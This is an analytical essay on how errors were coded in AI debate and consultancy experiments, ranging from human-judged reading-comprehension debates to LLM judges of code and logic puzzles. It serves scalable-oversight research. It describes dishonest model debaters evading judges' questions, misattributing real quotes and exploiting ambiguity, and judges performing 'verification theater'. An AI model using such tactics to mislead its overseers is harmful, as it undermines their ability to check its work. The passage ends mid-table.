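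Overlapping intervals do not settle whether one tag is more common than another, because both tags describe the same 24 debates. It is better to compare only the debates that have one tag and not the other. If the two tags were equally common, each of these debates would be equally likely to have either one. The top two tags are poor use of evidence by the honest debater, with 11 debates, and an inattentive judge, with 9. The difference between them would be clearest if all 9 debates with an inattentive judge also had the poor-evidence tag. Only two debates would then have just one of the tags, and in both it would be the poor-evidence tag. Two debates would share the same tag half the time even if the tags were equally common, so the data cannot show that poor evidence use was more common than inattentiveness, however the tags overlapped.

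The same reasoning applies to the next two tags, which were found in 7 and 6 debates, compared with 11 for poor evidence use. Even if poor evidence use occurred in every debate with those tags, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 11 and 7 one time in 8, and between 11 and 6 one time in 16. For lack of clash, found in five debates, it would be one time in 32, but only if poor evidence use occurred in all five. It is clearer that poor evidence use was more common than any tag found in only one or two debates, because even with no overlap, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 11 and 2 only about one time in 45.

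A small change in coding could also eliminate the lead. If a second coder removed the evidence tag from one debate and added the inattentiveness tag to another, the two tags would tie at ten.

Another problem with the consultancy percentages is that many of the tags could apply to only some of the consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, as random assignment would produce on average, they account for about 19 of the 25 wrong verdicts and honest consultants for about six. Judges therefore failed to extract key evidence in about 13 of the 19 cases where a dishonest consultant could have been hiding it. If the coders followed the definition literally, honest consultants used evidence poorly in five of about six possible cases. The published figure of 20% makes this error look much rarer than in debates, mostly because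 few of the consultancies with wrong verdicts had an honest consultant.

### Coding one debate

The published transcripts omit the tags, apart from occasional comments, but readers can try the codebook on them. In one debate, about the story "The Avenger", the question is what readers can understand about the opening scene by the end of the story. The honest debater argued that Robert, the narrator, feels emotional about killing a man called Peter despite being logical. The dishonest debater argued that Robert had become completely cold and logical.

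The judge started at 50% for each answer. The honest debater quoted the story's first paragraph, where Robert describes an emptiness and a tear running down his cheek. The dishonest debater retold the plot, in which scientists create superhumans of logic to fight alien invaders, and quoted Robert's later claim to be "a being of logic". The judge objected that the honest debater's argument was weak and relied on information from early in the story, then put 70% on the wrong answer and ended the debate.

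"Ended too early" clearly fits, since the judge stopped after one round, and Michael and colleagues offer the transcript as an example of that error. They call the verdict highly confident, which overstates the judge's 70% confidence. Stopping was also a poor choice under the scoring rule. Another round would have taken 0.05 points off the judge's score, which would have been worthwhile if the judge expected to become about 74% sure.

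"Last-minute swing" does not fit, even though the judge wrote about not normally flipping in the first round, because a judge at 50% has no side to switch from. The published totals also support this reading. The two timing errors together affected 33% of wrong debates, which is the sum of their separate rates, so no debate can have had both tags.

The judge complained about early information, but the question was about the opening scene, so the first paragraph was the right place for the honest debater to find evidence. A coder could tag the complaint as inattentiveness, because the judge missed a clear argument, or as a misreading of the question. Both tags would rest on the same remark, so applying both would count one mistake twice.

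The honest debater may also have used evidence poorly. The three quotations total about 130 of the 250 characters allowed. But a coder working from the transcript alone could not apply this tag with confidence, because only someone who knows the story can tell whether it contained better evidence.

The "lack of clash" tag should not apply to debates that ended after one round, because the debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's. Six debates ended this way. If the coders left the tag off all six, the five cases of missing clash came from the other 18 debates, which makes the rate 28% where clash was possible, compared with 21% across all 24.

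The answer might also count as implicit, since readers have to infer Robert's state of mind, although a tear is fairly direct evidence of emotion. Nothing the judge wrote suggests a false intuition or a problem with the debaters' style. A strict coder would give this debate one tag and a generous coder could give it four or five, so the average of 2.4 tags per debate partly depends on how generous the coders were.

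### Who did the coding

Petty, Mahdi, Michael and Rein, who co-wrote the paper, carried out the error analysis. All four had debated and judged in the experiment, so they may have had to explain some of their own wrong verdicts. They also ran feedback sessions in which participants went over debates that had gone wrong. They would have understood the stories and the participants unusually well, but they were not independent of the debates or of each other.

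They had surveys to help them. After each session, the participants wrote down why they thought the debate had turned out as it did. They also gave ratings from 1 to 5, several of which correspond closely to tags:

- The debaters rated how well each side had used the evidence available in the story.
- The debaters and the judge rated how clear the arguments were and how well the debaters had answered each other.
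- The debaters and the judge rated how sound the judge's reasoning had been.

Michael and colleagues report using the surveys in their analysis but give no rule for turning ratings into tags. A rule such as "apply the clash tag when the average rating is below 2" would have made the coding easy to repeat. Hindsight may also have biased the ratings, because the participants saw the correct answer before filling in the form. For example, a judge who has just learned that the tear mattered may well report having missed a clear argument.

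The paper gives no figure for agreement between coders, and the researchers do not say whether more than one person coded each transcript. With so few debates ending in wrong verdicts, a figure for each tag would have been unstable, but a rough figure for the common tags would have shown whether other readers see inattentive judges where the four researchers did. A check on agreement is also missing from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which a single language model labelled the behaviour of judges and critics and nobody compared its labels with a person's.

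### No family for dishonest tactics

None of the four families of tags covers the dishonest debater, whose actions appear only through their effect on someone else, as when the judge is "misled by intuition" or cannot extract evidence. There are no tags for evasion, control of the framework or shifts of meaning, which the OpenAI researchers had described. If a dishonest debater dodged a question and the judge lost track of it, a coder would have to record an inattentive judge or a confusing debate, and a confusing debate counts as the honest debater's error.

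Michael and colleagues looked for one of the older tactics, the obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the false step. They report that it was not a significant problem in their debates. They note that their setting was very different, with quotations from a text and a judge who could ask questions, and they suggest watching for the tactic on harder questions.

The team was more worried about dishonest debaters who played badly. These debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on it too easily, in which case part of the 84% accuracy came from weak opposition. The team considered such mistakes hard to identify, and tagging only wrong verdicts made them harder to find. Judges usually get the answer right when a dishonest debater blunders, so most of these mistakes would be in the 130 debates that nobody coded. Another team could look for them in the data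 that Michael, Rein, Bowman and their co-authors (2023) deposited in the university's archive.

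## The 2024 study with language-model debaters: a revised set of tags

Three months after the New York study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a revised version of that study's codebook on debates between language models. This second team took its questions from the same dataset and again hid the story from the judge. In the main test with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, argued both sides. It wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another copy, prompted to think like a judge, picked the most persuasive one.

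Debates lasted exactly three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round, with at most 150 words per argument, while consultants got 300. The researchers wanted to give debaters enough rounds to criticise each other and then defend themselves, and to prevent the early stopping that Michael and colleagues had seen. Judges in static sessions read a finished transcript, while those in interactive sessions could question the debaters between rounds. Interaction made no difference to accuracy in debates.

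The team hired 30 people as judges and kept 21, dropping those who disagreed most with the others or explained their answers badly. They did not use accuracy to choose, but later found that it would have ranked people in much the same way. So they had probably dropped the judges most likely to make careless mistakes before the final test. The remaining judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in that test and got 161 wrong. Their error rate was 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies.

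### Thirteen tags

To explain the 161 errors, the researchers read the transcripts, the judges' written explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. They could give each verdict several tags. Judges had to explain each answer before submitting it, and in the final test they did not find out whether they were right. Hindsight therefore could not affect their explanations, whereas it could affect the surveys in the New York study.

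The coders knew the right answers. Khan and colleagues do not say who the coders were or how many people read each transcript. They also do not report agreement between coders, although they had measured agreement between judges to select them.

The counts in brackets are again inferences from the published percentages.

| Family | Tag | Meaning | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies | Since 2023 |
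|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Cannot extract key evidence | The judge fails to get it out of a dishonest consultant | – | 74% (77) | Kept |
| Judge | Too trusting | The judge goes along with a dishonest consultant who has no plausible evidence | – | 14% (15) | New |
| Judge | Inattentiveness | The judge misreads the debate or overlooks key evidence | 25% (14) | 11% (11) | Redefined |
| Judge | Accident | The judge's explanation supports one answer, but the judge selects the other | 4% (2) | 3% (3) | New |
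| Judge | Invalid logic | The judge makes an invalid leap | 2% (1) | 4% (4) | New |
| Judge | Misled by intuition | The judge relies on a false intuition or prior belief | 5% (3) | 3% (3) | Redefined |
| Honest debater | Suboptimal evidence use | The debater chooses poor quotes | 67% (38) | 13% (13 or 14) | Redefined |
| Honest debater | Lack of clash | The debater does not respond adequately to the opponent | 26% (15) | – | Redefined |
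| Honest debater | Debate is confusing | Even an attentive judge would struggle to follow | 9% (5) | 1% (1) | Kept |
| Honest debater | Judge concern not addressed | The debater ignores the judge's questions | 5% (3) | 3% (3) | New |
| Honest debater | Uses unverified quotes | The debater's quotes do not match the story | 0% | 3% (3) | New |
| Subtle | Difficult to demonstrate via quotes | Quotes can hardly prove the correct answer | 26% (15) | 5% (5) | New |
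| Subtle | Correct answer is implicit | The answer needs large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 14% (8) | 4% (4) | Kept |

The counts assume that the 161 wrong cases were 57 debates and 104 consultancies, the only plausible split that fits the rounded percentages. With 56 wrong debates, for example, no whole number of debates rounds to 67%, and with 58, none rounds to 25%. On these counts, the coders applied about 1.8 tags per wrong debate and 1.4 per wrong consultancy, fewer than in the New York study.

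This study has more errors to count, so it is now clear that poor evidence use is the most common tag in debates. Its 95% Wilson interval is 54% to 78%, compared with 17% to 39% for each of the two tags tied for second. As in the New York study, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because several debates share each question, about ten in this case.

### What changed in the codebook

Seven tags from the earlier table remain, some with new definitions. Six are new, and eight have gone.

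The fixed number of rounds explains two of the omissions, since judges could no longer end a debate too early or stop immediately after changing sides. Longer debates may not always help, though. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, GPT-4-Turbo did best as a judge after one or two. In newer experiments with a proposer and a critic, reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judging models reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions.

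Stricter question selection probably explains why the "bad question" tag disappeared. Khan and colleagues also kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had called answerable and unambiguous, and they manually checked the questions given to human judges.

The other five omissions do not follow from the protocol. A judge of a three-round debate can still misread the question, fall for rhetoric or hold the honest debater's style against them. The answer can still depend on small differences in meaning, and an honest debater can still say something false, especially if it is a language model. The researchers don't explain why they dropped these tags. Perhaps the errors never occurred, or the coders put them under broader tags. "Inattentiveness" used to mean missing a clear argument by the honest debater, but now covers any misreading of the debate.

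Among the new tags, "uses unverified quotes" makes sense for language models, which can misquote a story they have been given. "Difficult to demonstrate via quotes" fits debates with short arguments, but the New York debaters also had little room to quote. Only the later study has a tag for ignored questions, and the protocol does not explain this difference, because judges could question debaters in both studies.

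The new definition of "misled by intuition" also no longer requires that the dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition, only that the judge relied on it. The codebook still has no family of tags for dishonest tactics.

### Whose fault the errors were

Khan and colleagues conclude from their table that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. The honest debater often missed a quote that would have settled the question, or repeated one from an earlier round. But the tag alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because coders who know the answer and have the whole story can often find a better quote. Nobody checked how often honest debaters also quoted poorly in the roughly 420 debates that judges got right.

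The rest of the study supports the conclusion better. The researchers built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection for persuasiveness, and ran a tournament between them. Debaters that won more often overall also had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and debates between copies of a stronger debater led to more accurate verdicts. Human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, although those debates used different questions. Dishonest debaters improved too, as Michael and colleagues had expected, but honest debaters improved more.

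The researchers used the two tags in the "subtle" family for errors they attributed to the question. A hard question can make a wrong verdict more likely, but few of these questions were too hard to judge correctly. When the researchers combined several judges' verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Judges must therefore have reached the correct verdict in most debates on nearly every question. Because each judge had read a different transcript, the researchers could not tell whether combining verdicts compensated for careless judges or for weak honest debaters. Giving the same transcript to several judges would have let them distinguish the two.

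The table attributes most errors in consultancies to judges who could not extract key evidence. However, in static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human judge read the finished exchange. The table combines static and interactive sessions, so an unknown share of these "judge errors" came from GPT-4-Turbo's weak questions.

The label is debatable even when a person asked the questions. In one interactive consultancy, the judge had to decide why nobody in a small town knew a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he was an interstellar visitor, but the consultant argued that he was using a fake name. When the judge asked for evidence that the name was fake, the consultant replied that nothing in the story suggested he was a recluse under his real name, which did not answer the request. It then repeated a quote from a post-office worker who had never heard of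 him. It never quoted a passage about Gorka's travels between star systems. The judge put 55% on the wrong answer.

OpenAI's researchers would have called this evasion. The 2024 codebook has a tag for honest debaters who ignore a judge's concern, but not for dishonest ones, so the coders recorded that the judge could not extract the evidence. They could also have called the judge too trusting, because the consultant had given almost no evidence that the name was fake. The townspeople would be expected not to know Gorka whichever answer was correct.

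The judge's 55% was also the lowest confidence the software allowed. In static debates, about 12% of verdicts were wrong, and judges were less than 75% sure in about two-thirds of those. They were at least 75% sure in 65% of all verdicts, and 94% of these were right, so confident verdicts account for only about 4 of the 12 percentage points of error.

### Labelling quotes by rule

Khan and colleagues also used software to label the debaters' quotes. The program worked as follows:

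1. The debater put special markers around each quote.
2. The program removed punctuation and capital letters from the quote and the story.
3. If the quote then appeared word for word in the story, the program labelled it "verified". Otherwise it was "unverified".
4. The program ignored text in ordinary quotation marks, and judges had instructions to treat it as unverified.

Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. A quote with one wrong word was marked unverified, as was an invented one. For a separate analysis of the debaters, the researchers counted a quote as fake if it was more than seven words long and shared no short sequences of words with the story. This rule distinguishes invented quotes from those with one wrong word, but it misses invented quotes of seven words or fewer.

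Rules like these give the same result every time, so there is no disagreement between coders to measure. The researchers could apply them to debates on 400 questions with many different debaters, regardless of the verdict. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes. GPT-4-Turbo used fewer fake quotes than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more.

Both the judging model and the model that picked the most persuasive version of each argument had instructions to trust only verified quotes. A debater could therefore count as "stronger" simply by using accurate quotes, so this result does not show that better debaters naturally quote accurately.

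Software can also change a quote's label without changing its words, so the researchers could test the label's effect. They relabelled one debater's verified quotes as unverified and ran the judging model again. With their first instructions, accuracy hardly changed, so the judge had not been using the labels. With stricter instructions, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes were relabelled and low when the honest debater's were. The hand-applied tags can't be tested this way, because nobody can remove a judge's inattentiveness from a finished debate and see whether the verdict changes.

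A verified quote can still mislead. One debate was about what a man called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul tells the narrator that he is researching a source of meat, and the narrator replies that he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's reply word for word but attributed it to Paul. The program verified the quote because the words were in the story.

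The honest debater objected that the narrator had said this, but used the same quote about meat in all three rounds. In the story's next line, Paul frowns and complains that the tourist business could spoil good meat. Quoting that line together with the end of the narrator's reply would have made it clear who was speaking. The judge noticed that neither side had shown who said what, but leaned towards the dishonest debater because the program had highlighted the whole statement as a quote, even though it had highlighted the honest debater's quote too.

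Khan and colleagues present this debate as an example of poor evidence use. A second coder might add "invalid logic", since highlighting a quote doesn't show who said it. The codebook has no tag for misattributing a real quote, as the dishonest debater did here.

In another published debate, a dishonest debater tried something similar and lost. The question was about a girl called Teena, who goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. The dishonest debater quoted Eddie's real explanation of isotopes but claimed that he gave it during the hike. The honest debater replied by quoting the question from Teena's mother that had started a conversation about isotopes at dinner, and the judge ended 85% sure of the correct answer. The dishonest debaters in both debates took a real quote out of context, but only the honest debater in the second found a quote that supplied the context. This supports the coders'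 diagnosis of the Tangier debate.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses the same verified and unverified labels in debates about whether a model's response contains an error. The debaters quote from a list of requirements, and an exact match still cannot show whether a debater has applied a requirement correctly.

### Code debates without a codebook

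A later New York project tried to give debaters a better understanding of the subject than the judges had, instead of access to a text hidden from the judges. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which five people who could not program judged debates about computer code. All five had worked on the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues. They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was correct. GPT-4-Turbo debated in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second, which used harder questions.

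Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot. They were right in all 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. Nobody classified the five errors by cause, though the write-up includes excerpts from the judges' explanations and general remarks about what went wrong.

Both debates that went wrong in the first pilot were about the same function. It looks like a routine for converting a number to another base, but it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222. The wrong answer was 22, which is 8 in base 3. The debaters may have mistaken the function for a real base converter, or the dishonest debater may have exploited the resemblance. It is unclear from the write-up which happened, and a codebook like the one from 2024 would need a different tag for each.

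The researchers were more concerned about the correct verdicts. They had wanted consultants who could fool non-experts, but the dishonest models often made their dishonesty obvious. One admitted that its own answer was implausible. Another defended a wrong output by appealing to the code's "metaphorical" meaning. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if the prompt hinted at misleading the judge, and it sometimes switched sides on easy questions. The honest debaters also made more mistakes on harder questions. The team dropped the project in this form because they could learn little about debate from high accuracy against such poor liars.

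Some correct verdicts also rested on bad reasoning, which a codebook for wrong verdicts would not capture. One judge trusted a consultant because it repeated the same evidence each time the judge rephrased the question. The evidence was a list of four values that the function had supposedly calculated. Working through the code by hand shows that the third was wrong, although the final answer was right.

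In their newer code debates, Elasky and colleagues looked at how judges failed and found that the weakest judges summarised the arguments instead of checking them.

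## Errors of model judges: 24 hand-read failures and a review of verification

Both error tables so far describe mistakes by human judges. In many later experiments the judge is a language model, which can give thousands of verdicts in the time a person needs to read a few transcripts. Researchers have far more errors than they can read closely, so the causes they find depend on which errors they choose to read.

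Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with about five million language model calls. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and four models of varying strength judged them. To find out how debate fails, the researchers read 24 debates in which the strongest judge, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve came from ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, and twelve from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that language models tend to answer with popular falsehoods. The researchers assigned each error one main cause.

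| Main cause | ProntoQA | TruthfulQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge makes a logical error | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| The question is ambiguous, and the dishonest debater reads it in a way that suits the wrong answer | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The honest debater argues poorly | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The judge is inattentive, and the dishonest debater steers it towards only part of the question | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The judge would need outside facts to decide | 0 | 1 | 1 |

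On ProntoQA, the honest debater often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, traced most errors in debates to the honest debater's poor quotes. Much of this difference comes from the tasks, because the judges in Khan and colleagues' study depended on the debaters for evidence, while a judge on ProntoQA or TruthfulQA sees everything the debaters see.

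The causes involving ambiguity and inattention each combine an error with a tactic, and together they account for eight of the twelve TruthfulQA failures. A coder using the New York tags, which leave out dishonest tactics, might have tagged the six ambiguous questions as "focuses on semantics".

Kenton and colleagues do not say who read the transcripts, how they chose these 24 from all the wrong verdicts, or whether a second person checked the causes. By default, their judges also gave only an answer, without reasoning. (Asking them to reason first either made no clear difference to accuracy or lowered it.) Without that reasoning, a reader cannot see a judge make a logical error, only that the judge had the premises and a valid argument and still chose the other answer, which a distracted judge might also do.

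### Why half the failures look like logical errors

A ProntoQA question gives premises such as "Fae is a cat" and a conclusion about Fae to mark true or false. One of the two answers is a correct chain of reasoning, and the researchers made the other by swapping "is" and "is not" in that chain. The question contains every relevant fact, and its wording leaves little room for interpretation, so a judge who answers wrongly has almost certainly made a logical error. TruthfulQA questions, by contrast, are about the real world and use ordinary language, so they can be ambiguous or leave out relevant facts.

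Logical errors make up 12 of the 24 failures, but only because the researchers read the same number from each task. Let w be the share of transcripts that come from ProntoQA. If the rates within each task stay the same, then

share of logical errors = (11/12) × w + (1/12) × (1 − w)

share of ambiguous questions = (6/12) × (1 − w)

| Share from ProntoQA (w) | Logical errors | Ambiguous questions |
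|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 71% | 13% |

Even if the judge doesn't change, ambiguity becomes the leading cause once less than 5/16 (about 31%) of the transcripts come from ProntoQA.

The difference between the tasks is much better supported than the pooled figure. If the cause of an error had nothing to do with the task, twelve logical errors would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 1 only about one time in 9,300. Weighting each task by its number of wrong verdicts would make the pooled figure more meaningful, but it would still describe only two of the nine tasks. The researchers read no failures from the mathematics, science, image or reading tasks.

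Debate may not have caused all 24 failures. On tasks without a hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more accurate when it answered questions alone than when it judged debates between copies of itself. The failures may therefore include some questions that the judge would have got right without a debate and others that it would have got wrong anyway. Coding the two groups separately would have shown which kinds of error debate introduced.

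Even the label for missing facts depends partly on how the debaters behave. In a published TruthfulQA consultancy, the consultant argued that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge could not look this up, so it asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but never an opponent, and the judge ruled against the consultant for repeatedly avoiding the question. If the consultant had made up an opponent, the judge might have had no way to decide.

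### Faulty answer keys

A judge can also appear to make an error when the answer key is wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. They attributed this to the judge, which tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible when both debaters were wrong.

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, written with Goyal, gave a different explanation for the results on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. After a debate, judges had endorsed 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. But many of the tests were faulty. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but its test required nine. The judge accepted both debaters' programs, which produced ten dates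 and so failed the test. A review by language models found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

Coders who trusted the tests would have tagged that verdict as a judge's error, though a careful reading of the transcript would have found no error. For their main experiments, the researchers moved to two sets of tasks with more reliable answers. The first is 976 competitive-programming problems with hidden tests. The second is the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require a solver to infer a rule from examples and produce a grid of coloured cells that matches the hidden solution exactly.

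### Four classes of verdict

In these experiments, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic, a second copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue their positions to a weaker model from the same family, which judges whether the solution is correct. Neither is assigned a wrong answer to defend, so neither has the fixed role of honest or dishonest debater, and both can be right or both wrong. In the comparison protocol, a form of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

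Since the judge either endorses the solution or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The solution is correct | The solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge endorses it | True positive | False positive |
| The judge rejects it | False negative | True negative |

The difference between false positives and false negatives matters if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because a false positive rewards bad work, while a false negative only withholds a reward from good work. False positives made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and format.

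The main measure of success is macro-F1. Writing TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of each outcome, it is the average of two scores:

F1 for correct solutions = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that marks every solution correct has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

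Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five debater-judge pairs: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and the larger pair from Alibaba's Qwen family. It made no detectable difference for the smaller Qwen pair or for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models. Most of the gain came from fewer false positives, which fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for the Gemini pair.

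A commenter worried that macro-F1 might overstate the benefit of debate, because judges in consultancies endorse more solutions and macro-F1 penalises judges who favour one verdict. Elasky and colleagues responded by publishing plain accuracy. With debate, accuracy was about 11 points higher for each of the pairs working on logic puzzles and 8 points higher for the larger Qwen pair, with no clear change for the other two pairs, so the difference between pairs that improved and pairs that did not does not depend on the measure.

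### Checking a claim or summarising testimony

To explain the split, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reviews how judges reached their verdicts and sorts their reasoning into four modes.

| Mode | What the judge does | How common it was among errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own work, for example by tracing the code, deriving the rule or building a counterexample | 35% of gpt-oss errors in consultancy, none in debate |
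| Shortcut | Restates a debater's claim as if that proved it, defers to agreement between the debaters, or gives a verdict with nothing to support it | 92–100% of false positives for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair |
| Frame inheritance | Accepts the proposer's rule or way of dividing up the problem, then checks the solution against that instead of the original problem | 89–100% of false positives on logic puzzles |
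| Rationalisation | Constructs a plausible argument for the wrong verdict | 67–100% of false negatives |

The paper's explanation distinguishes between treating a critic's objection as a claim and treating it as testimony. A judge that treats it as a claim works through the disputed case to see whether the critic is right, while one that treats it as testimony reports what the critic said and what the proposer replied, then decides whom to believe.

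One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program treated s as too small only when it was below n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. With three nodes, the sizes are at least 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. A judge that saw only the program reran the sample inputs and one trivial case, filled in a table of ticks and endorsed the program. The reviewer called this "verification theater". After a debate where the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge derived the bound for itself, traced the case n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

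A gpt-oss judge failed on a problem where the correct output for an input of 0 is 1. The proposer's program prints 4. The critic singled out this input but wrongly gave the program's output as 0. The judge then wrote a table whose row for 0 listed a special case that prints 1. The program has no such special case, but the judge was 99% confident that the program was correct.

The paper presents this as a typical case of summarising testimony, but another coder could reasonably call it a botched check, because the judge considered the right input and got the program wrong. The gpt-oss judge and the judge with the table of ticks both produced what looked like verification, and a coder has to work through the program to see that it wasn't. Frame inheritance creates a similar difficulty, because the judge may do a lot of careful checking against the wrong standard.

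### How the review worked

Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, did all the coding by reading each transcript and answering a questionnaire about it. The questions included whether the judge made its own derivation, whether it relied on the debaters' statements, and whether it constructed an explanation for endorsing a wrong solution. The researchers then pooled finer tags into the four modes. They define the modes in an appendix but do not list all the tags that went into them.

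The questionnaire differed by class of verdict, so the reviewer knew whether the judge had been right, which could introduce hindsight bias. It also makes the classes harder to compare. The paper concludes that false positives come from the judge doing too little work and false negatives from doing the wrong work, but the reviewer answered different questions about each.

The researchers reviewed every logic puzzle transcript from both pairings. For code, they took about 20 problems from each of the four classes in the larger Qwen pair's results, then reviewed the same problems for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge verified the solution.

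| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | Solution only | Debate | Solution and critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

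The three pairings that benefited from debate, shown in the top rows, had verification rates between 78% and 100%. In the bottom two rows, verification fell once a critic was present, to 16–31% for gpt-oss and 25–53% for the smaller Qwen pair.

Each figure for code comes from 51 to 89 reviewed transcripts, so it is uncertain by about 10 to 13 points either way. The fall for gpt-oss is far too large to be sampling error. For the smaller Qwen pair, the fall from 61% to 25% is also clear, but the fall from 67% in consultancy to 53% in full debate might be due to chance.

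Reviewing the same problems for each pairing makes the comparison between them fairer, but the rates do not describe a typical set of verdicts. The sample took roughly equal numbers of true positives and true negatives, whereas in the larger Qwen pair's debates true positives outnumbered true negatives by about four to one. If a judge verified 20% of the solutions it correctly endorsed and 60% of those it correctly rejected, its overall rate would be 40% in an equal mix and 28% in a four-to-one mix. The same problem arose with ProntoQA and TruthfulQA, but there it involved tasks instead of classes of verdict.

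Some of the paper's ranges also include very small groups. The Opus judge wrongly rejected a correct solution in only one of its 119 full debates, so any percentage for that group is based on a single transcript.

### Categories added during the review

When a new behaviour turned up during the review, the researchers added a category for it, but they did not go back to transcripts they had already reviewed. They acknowledge that their figures for rarer categories may therefore be slightly too low.

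The later a category was added to the list, the more the review undercounts it. If a behaviour occurs at a steady rate r and its category is added after a fraction a of the transcripts has been reviewed, the review will find it at a rate of r × (1 − a). A category added halfway through would appear half as common as it is. Dividing the count by only the number of transcripts reviewed after the category was added would correct this, provided the transcripts were reviewed in random order.

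The growing list of categories could also affect comparisons between models. The researchers trust large differences between groups more than absolute rates, because a reviewer with a constant bias would shift every group by the same amount. But adding categories during the review could shift some groups more than others. If the reviewer finished the larger Qwen pair before starting on gpt-oss, a category added in between could appear only for gpt-oss. The paper does not give the review order. Verification was presumably on the list from the start, so its rates should be affected less, although the reviewer could have used a late category such as "verification theater" for transcripts they would earlier have counted as verification.

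The usual remedy is to recode. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways models gain improper access to test material, set out a procedure for this. Two outside coders would try the codebook on nine documents, the team would fix any faulty rules, and the coders would label the same nine again before the main work began. The team departed from its plan on two steps, but its coders did work from a frozen codebook. When a model is the reviewer, rereading old transcripts takes only money and computing time.

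Nobody measured agreement between the Claude reviewer and a person, or between Claude and another model. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests what such a comparison might find. Two people applied its categories of reasoning failure with a kappa of 0.906, but when two language models labelled 600 outputs, their agreement ranged from 90% on outputs with no failure to 8% and 0% on the two subtlest categories. Telling a real check from a convincing imitation may be similarly subtle.

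Claude Opus also reviewed another Opus model and labelled its judging as verification 98% to 100% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that model graders slightly favour answers from their own family, even after accounting for answer quality. However, in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), a Claude model settled 311 cases coded by models from three companies, and its rulings overlapped least with the codes from Anthropic's model. Favouritism could not explain the fall for gpt-oss, because the same reviewer gave gpt-oss high rates when there was no critic.

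A bias specific to debates is harder to rule out. If a judge reaches the critic's conclusion independently, what it writes will resemble the critic's argument, and a reviewer could mistake it for a summary of that argument. But the rates for the stronger judges did not fall when a critic was present, so this bias alone would not produce the pattern.

### Does low verification explain the null results?

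According to the paper, debate helps when the critic tells correct solutions from wrong ones better than the unaided judge does, and the judge verifies what the critic says. Both conditions held for three of the five pairings and failed for the other two. With so few pairings, and none in which only one condition held, the main results cannot show whether verification matters. The error rates suggest that verification may not matter.

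| Debater and judge | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
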